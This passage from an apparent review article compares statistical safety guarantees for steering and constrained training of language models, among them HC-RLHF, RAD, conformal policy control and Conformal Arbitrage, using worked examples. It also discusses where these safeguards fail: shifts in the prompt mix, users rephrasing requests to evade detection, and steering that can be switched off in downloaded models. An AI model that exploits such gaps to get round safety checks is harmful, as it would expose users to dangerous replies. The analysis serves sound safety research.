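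Human ratings could settle whether the scores stay accurate, but Chittepu and colleagues report only ratings by models. The main experiments on over-optimisation used gold reward models, classifiers or questions with known answers. People rated the output of DExperts, COLD, and Mix and Match. Of these, only DExperts was tested on harmful text, and the raters found a smaller improvement than the classifier had. Einbinder and colleagues also checked some of their automatic safety labels by hand.

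Human judgement is also noisy. The annotators for Safe RLHF disagreed about a third of the time. A direct test of over-optimisation with several objectives would need many people to rate helpfulness and harm separately in replies selected from both small and large pools.

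## How far safety can be relied on

A developer who steers a model for safety needs some assurance that replies nobody has checked will be safe. Several methods offer mathematical guarantees, but these bound different quantities, and each depends on conditions that real systems only partly meet. How reliable these guarantees are in practice affects the last point of dispute, which is whether steering can enforce safety or developers should leave that to training and separate checks.

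### What the guarantees cover

LARA, value-filtered decoding and InferenceGuard act during generation, but researchers have developed stricter statistical limits mainly for training a model or replacing one model with another. HC-RLHF, the method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, tests a newly trained model before anyone uses it. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi et al., 2026) presents RAD, a training method that can target the highest costs as well as the average. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang et al., 2026) describes a way to limit how far a new model may depart from one the developer already accepts as safe.

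| Method | What the guarantee bounds | For which prompts | What must be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| LARA | Average cost | The average over prompts like those in the calibration set | The program samples whole replies from the tilted distribution |
| Value-filtered decoding | Share of safe replies changed needlessly | The average over prompts like those in the calibration set | The calibration replies are safe and typical of the base model |
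| InferenceGuard | Total cost of every reply | Every prompt that some policy can answer within budget | Costs are never negative, and the program finds the best policy |
| HC-RLHF | Chance of releasing a model whose average cost is too high | The average over prompts like the held-out ones | The average cost in the test follows a normal distribution |
| RAD | A weighted average of costs, relative to the original model | The average over prompts like those in training | Costs rise at none of the levels that count |
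| Conformal policy control | Average loss | The average over prompts like those in the calibration set | The starting model is safe, and the program uses exact probability weights |

Cost here is the score that a cost model or judge assigns, so a harmful reply with a low cost counts as safe in every row. Only InferenceGuard's guarantee covers each reply, and it applies to an ideal program that the real one approximates. The other guarantees allow some very harmful replies.

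Einbinder and colleagues also prove that if the program knew the exact probability of a safe ending, value-filtered decoding would never lower that probability and would keep it at or above the threshold c throughout the reply. With c at 0.95, at most 5% of replies to any prompt would be unsafe. But for a base model that answers safely 90% of the time, the bound on needless changes at this threshold exceeds 100%, so the filter might alter every safe reply. Real programs can only estimate the probability, and the safety guarantee doesn't hold for estimates, even after calibration.

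### High confidence in an average

A model whose average cost looks acceptable on a sample of prompts may still be over budget. HC-RLHF adds a margin for this uncertainty. It divides the prompts into two sets and trains the model on one of them, keeping the average cost plus a multiple of the standard deviation within the budget. It then generates replies to the held-out prompts and computes

upper limit = average cost + t · s/√m

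where m is the number of held-out prompts and s is the standard deviation of their costs. The factor t comes from Student's t distribution and is about 1.28 for 90% confidence with a large sample. If the upper limit is within the budget, the developer gets the model. Otherwise the program returns "No Solution Found".

Suppose a model's average cost is 0.1 below the budget and s is 5. With 1,000 held-out prompts, the upper limit is 0.1 above the budget, so the program rejects the model. With 10,000 prompts and the same average, the upper limit is 0.04 below the budget, and the model passes.

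At this setting, the chance of releasing a model whose true average cost is over budget is at most 10%. The guarantee covers only the average, so a model can stay within budget and still give dangerous replies if very safe ones offset them.

In 30 runs with Qwen2-1.5B, each using 1,000 resampled prompts, HC-RLHF never returned a model that was over budget. This fits the theorem, but the true failure rate could still be nearly 10%, the most that the researchers had allowed, and so few runs could easily have missed a small violation. With Llama-3.2-3B, in one run at each of five budgets, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. On 100 test prompts, GPT-4 chose HC-RLHF over Safe RLHF 55 times to 30 for helpfulness and 46 times to 29 for harmlessness.

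The final test doesn't depend on how the model was produced, so a developer could also apply it to a steered model with fixed weights. Trying different weights on the same held-out prompts until one set passed would void the guarantee, because an unsafe setting would eventually pass by chance. Each further attempt would need fresh prompts or a wider margin.

### Limits on the worst replies

A developer can also limit the average harm score of the most harmful replies, such as the worst tenth. Financial analysts call this measure conditional value at risk, or CVaR.

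In the lock example, the cost of a reply is 1 minus its safety score, and an average budget of 0.5 allows the full answer A 34% of the time. The worst tenth of replies is then all A, with an average cost of 1. If the developer limits that average to 0.8, at most half of the worst tenth can be A, so A can make up at most 5% of all replies. The best distribution within this limit gives A 5%, B 66% and C 29%. Reducing A to 5% by raising the safety weight would mean refusing 84% of the time. The limit on the worst tenth avoids this because it penalises only costs higher than B's.

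The limit is much weaker when it applies to all prompts together. If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous and the model answers every such prompt in full, those answers make up only 1% of the worst tenth of all replies.

RAD compares the costs of the new model's replies with those of the original model at each level of the distribution, for example median with median and 90th percentile with 90th percentile. If Q(q) is the cost at level q, training has to achieve

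∫ w(q) · max(0, Q_original(q) − Q_new(q)) dq ≥ κ

where κ is the required improvement and w(q) sets how much each level counts. Equal weights treat all levels alike. The CVaR version counts only the highest costs.

This formula adds up improvements and ignores deteriorations. Suppose half of the original model's replies have a cost of 0 and half have a cost of 10, while half of the new model's have a cost of −40 and half have a cost of 20. With equal weights, the formula gives an improvement of 20, well above the 10 that the experiments required, even though the costs of the worse half have doubled. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the full improvement in risk follows only if no level gets worse, and they expect such deteriorations to shrink during training. Counting only the worse half would remove the problem in this example, because the formula would then give an improvement of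 zero.

Each version of Qwen2.5-3B was trained three times. The table shows the share of replies to BeaverTails prompts that the study's cost model classed as safe. It also shows how often GPT-4o-mini judged RAD's reply to a HarmBench prompt less or more harmful than Safe RLHF's. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Training method | Safe replies | Less harmful than Safe RLHF | More harmful than Safe RLHF |
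|---|---|---|---|
| Basic instruction training | 55% | – | – |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| RAD, CVaR | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |

Comparing the whole distribution with equal weights did not improve on Safe RLHF. The CVaR version reduced unsafe replies from 7% to 3%, but its average cost was higher and its replies were less helpful than Safe RLHF's. The cost model that guided the training also produced these safety figures, so HarmBench is the more independent test. On HarmBench, the CVaR version led by about 4 points, which was less than the variation between training runs.

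*Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) applies tail limits to diffusion models during generation, without changing the model. It combines average cost with CVaR under a KL penalty. Its guarantees must also account for errors in the value functions that guide the sampling.

### Staying close to a safe model

Conformal methods use a calibration set to choose a setting that keeps the average loss on new examples within a stated tolerance. They need no model of how the data arise, but the new examples must come from the same source as the calibration set. Conformal policy control applies this idea to a change of model. It gives each reply a probability proportional to

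min(new model's probability, b × safe model's probability)

where b is a cap. With a small b the result stays close to the safe model, and with a large b it approaches the new one.

Suppose the safe model gives A, B and C probabilities of 2%, 28% and 70%, and the new model gives them 50%, 40% and 10%. Only A is unsafe, and C is a refusal. If the developer tolerates A up to 5% of the time, the largest allowed cap is 1. The combined model then gives A 5%, B 70% and C 25%, so refusals fall from 70% to 25%.

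For a real model, the program estimates the risk from the safe model's past replies and a record of which ones broke the rules. It gives more weight to replies that the combined model would produce more often, and adds an imaginary reply with the largest possible loss as a precaution. Starting from the safe end, it raises b until the estimated loss exceeds the tolerance α, then keeps the last value that passed. The average loss is at most

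α + max(α, B − α) · ε

where B is the largest possible loss. The term ε measures how much the cap would change, relative to its size, if another example replaced one in the calibration set. With α at 5%, B at 1 and ε at 0.01, the limit is just under 6%. The theorem requires exact weights for the past replies, which take too long to compute, so the program approximates them.

None of the experiments involved harmful chat replies. In one, a related conformal method removed doubtful claims from medical answers. It kept the share of false claims among the remaining ones at or below every target, and retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives. In another, conformal policy control kept rule violations at a target of 20% while choosing training data. In a third, a small language model designed sequences for an artificial problem that imitates molecular design. Without a limit on violations,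 more than 80% of its proposals eventually broke the rules. Limits above 60% gave slightly better designs than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. Limits this high may suit laboratory searches, but they are far too loose for preventing dangerous instructions.

Stricter limits require more calibration data. The simplest conformal method adds an imaginary worst case to the n calibration examples, and this case makes up 1/(n + 1) of the estimate. Even if none of the calibration examples is a failure, a limit of 0.1% requires at least 999 examples, and a limit of 0.001% requires at least 99,999. Prinster and colleagues add that a guarantee about the average is less informative about whether a particular reply suits a particular prompt.

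*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) is closer to steering because it reweights the model's distribution towards more reliable answers. Earlier conformal methods deleted doubtful claims from a finished answer and then had to repair the text. The new method addresses false claims rather than harmful requests.

### What finite tests can show

If replies fail independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper limit on p of about 3/n.

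| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in ten million replies |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 10 |

A single failure in 3,000 tests would raise the upper limit to 0.16%.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that evaluations typically use hundreds to thousands of prompts, while deployed models process billions a day. It proposes measuring how likely each test prompt is to produce an unwanted reply, even if no such reply appears during testing, and extrapolating from the highest of these probabilities. When 900 prompts were used to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. This method makes small tests more informative, but a tenfold error can be the difference between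 a tolerable risk and an intolerable one.

The 3/n rule also holds only if the test prompts resemble real ones and the judge recognises every failure. If the judge misses a tenth of failures at random, the upper limit on the failure rate rises by about 11%. Running more tests will not reveal a whole category of harm that the judge fails to recognise.

### The case against relying on steering

The proven guarantees may not apply in practice, because people may not use the system under the conditions the proofs assume. Suppose a model fails on 5% of risky prompts and never on others. If 1% of the calibration prompts are risky, the measured failure rate is 0.05%. If 20% of real prompts are risky, the true rate is 1%, twenty times higher. The resampling that Chittepu and colleagues use in LARA gives only limited protection against this, because every resample consists of prompts from the same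 set.

Some users also look for failures on purpose, and a low average failure rate offers little protection if they can find the prompts that cause them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* acknowledges that users may rephrase requests to evade detection, which would weaken its guarantee. Ji and colleagues leave deliberate attacks on InferenceGuard to future work. ALIGNBEAM greatly increased refusals of openly harmful requests but barely affected refusals of disguised ones.

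Steering also leaves the base model intact. Anyone who runs a downloaded model controls the decoder and can set the safety weight to zero or make it negative. This is mainly a problem for downloadable models, because a company that runs the model on its own servers keeps control of the decoder. Training doesn't fully protect downloadable models either, since Einbinder and colleagues note that further fine-tuning can damage a model's alignment. But steering is easier to remove, because turning it off only requires changing a setting, while retraining a model requires data and computation.

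### Training and separate classifiers

Constrained training has produced better results so far. Safe RLHF achieved a better balance of helpfulness and harmlessness than LARA's best method, and RAD and HC-RLHF both report improvements on Safe RLHF. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats a user's interactions with a model as a continuing series rather than a single exchange, and proves that two constrained training algorithms converge. Convergence shows that training reaches its stated goal, but the cost signal may still miss some harms.

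The question of weights also arises in training, where developers have combined objectives in similar ways. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) and Mu and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) combined the outputs of separate models for helpfulness and safety. Touvron and colleagues at Meta (2023) used the safety model as a constraint when training Llama 2. These developers settled the balance before release, so users could not adjust it.

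A separate classifier checks the prompt, the reply or both, and blocks whatever it classifies as too risky, however helpful the reply is. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *Conformal Arbitrage*, note that leading AI companies already deploy moderation models. But as Einbinder and colleagues point out, a classifier does not determine what the model should write instead. In the lock example, it could block A but would not make the model write B.

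Classifiers make mistakes too. Suppose 0.1% of ten million requests are dangerous, and a classifier catches 95% of those while wrongly blocking 1% of the rest. It stops 9,500 dangerous requests, misses 500 and blocks 99,900 harmless ones. Wachi and colleagues found in their tests that the share of unsafe replies that get through also depends on how the system ranks the replies its classifier accepts.

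### Combining the layers

Supporters of steering can reply that rules change faster than models can be retrained. When the budget changes, LARA requires only a new search for λ, and conformal policy control can reuse the same two models at a different tolerance.

Steering can also add to the protection from safety training. In the tests of InferenceGuard, steering the safety-trained Beaver produced more safe replies than using Beaver without steering or steering Alpaca, which had no safety training. But Beaver and the cost model that steered and scored its replies come from the same research group, so training and steering may both miss the same kinds of unsafe replies.

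A second safety layer, like a second model in an ensemble of safety models, helps little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. For example, an output classifier based on the cost model that already steers the reply would add almost no protection.

Conformal Arbitrage combines two unmodified models, a helpful one called the Primary and a cautious one called the Guardian. The Primary scores several candidate replies, and the method keeps those within a margin λ of the highest score. If only one remains, the method returns it. Otherwise, the Guardian chooses among them. A human expert can also act as the Guardian.

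In the lock example, if the Primary uses the helpfulness scores and the Guardian uses the safety scores, a margin below 0.6 keeps only A. A margin of at least 0.6 but below 1 keeps A and B, and the Guardian selects B, which no weighted sum could select. A margin of 1 keeps all three, and the Guardian selects C.

The program sets λ using a few hundred calibration examples. The loss for each example is the safety given up by discarding candidates, measured by the Guardian's scores, and the average loss is guaranteed to stay within the chosen tolerance. With 300 examples and losses between 0 and 1, the lowest tolerance it can guarantee is about 0.33%. In tests with GPT-4.1 models, including a test of helpfulness and harmlessness, Overman and Bayati found that this rule gave better trade-offs than sending requests to one model or the other at random.

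The main tests of MOD, GenARM, LARA, InferenceGuard and value-filtered decoding used research datasets, mostly with models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They do not show how well a safety weight would keep working over months of use, as users learned where it failed and the developer adjusted it in response.
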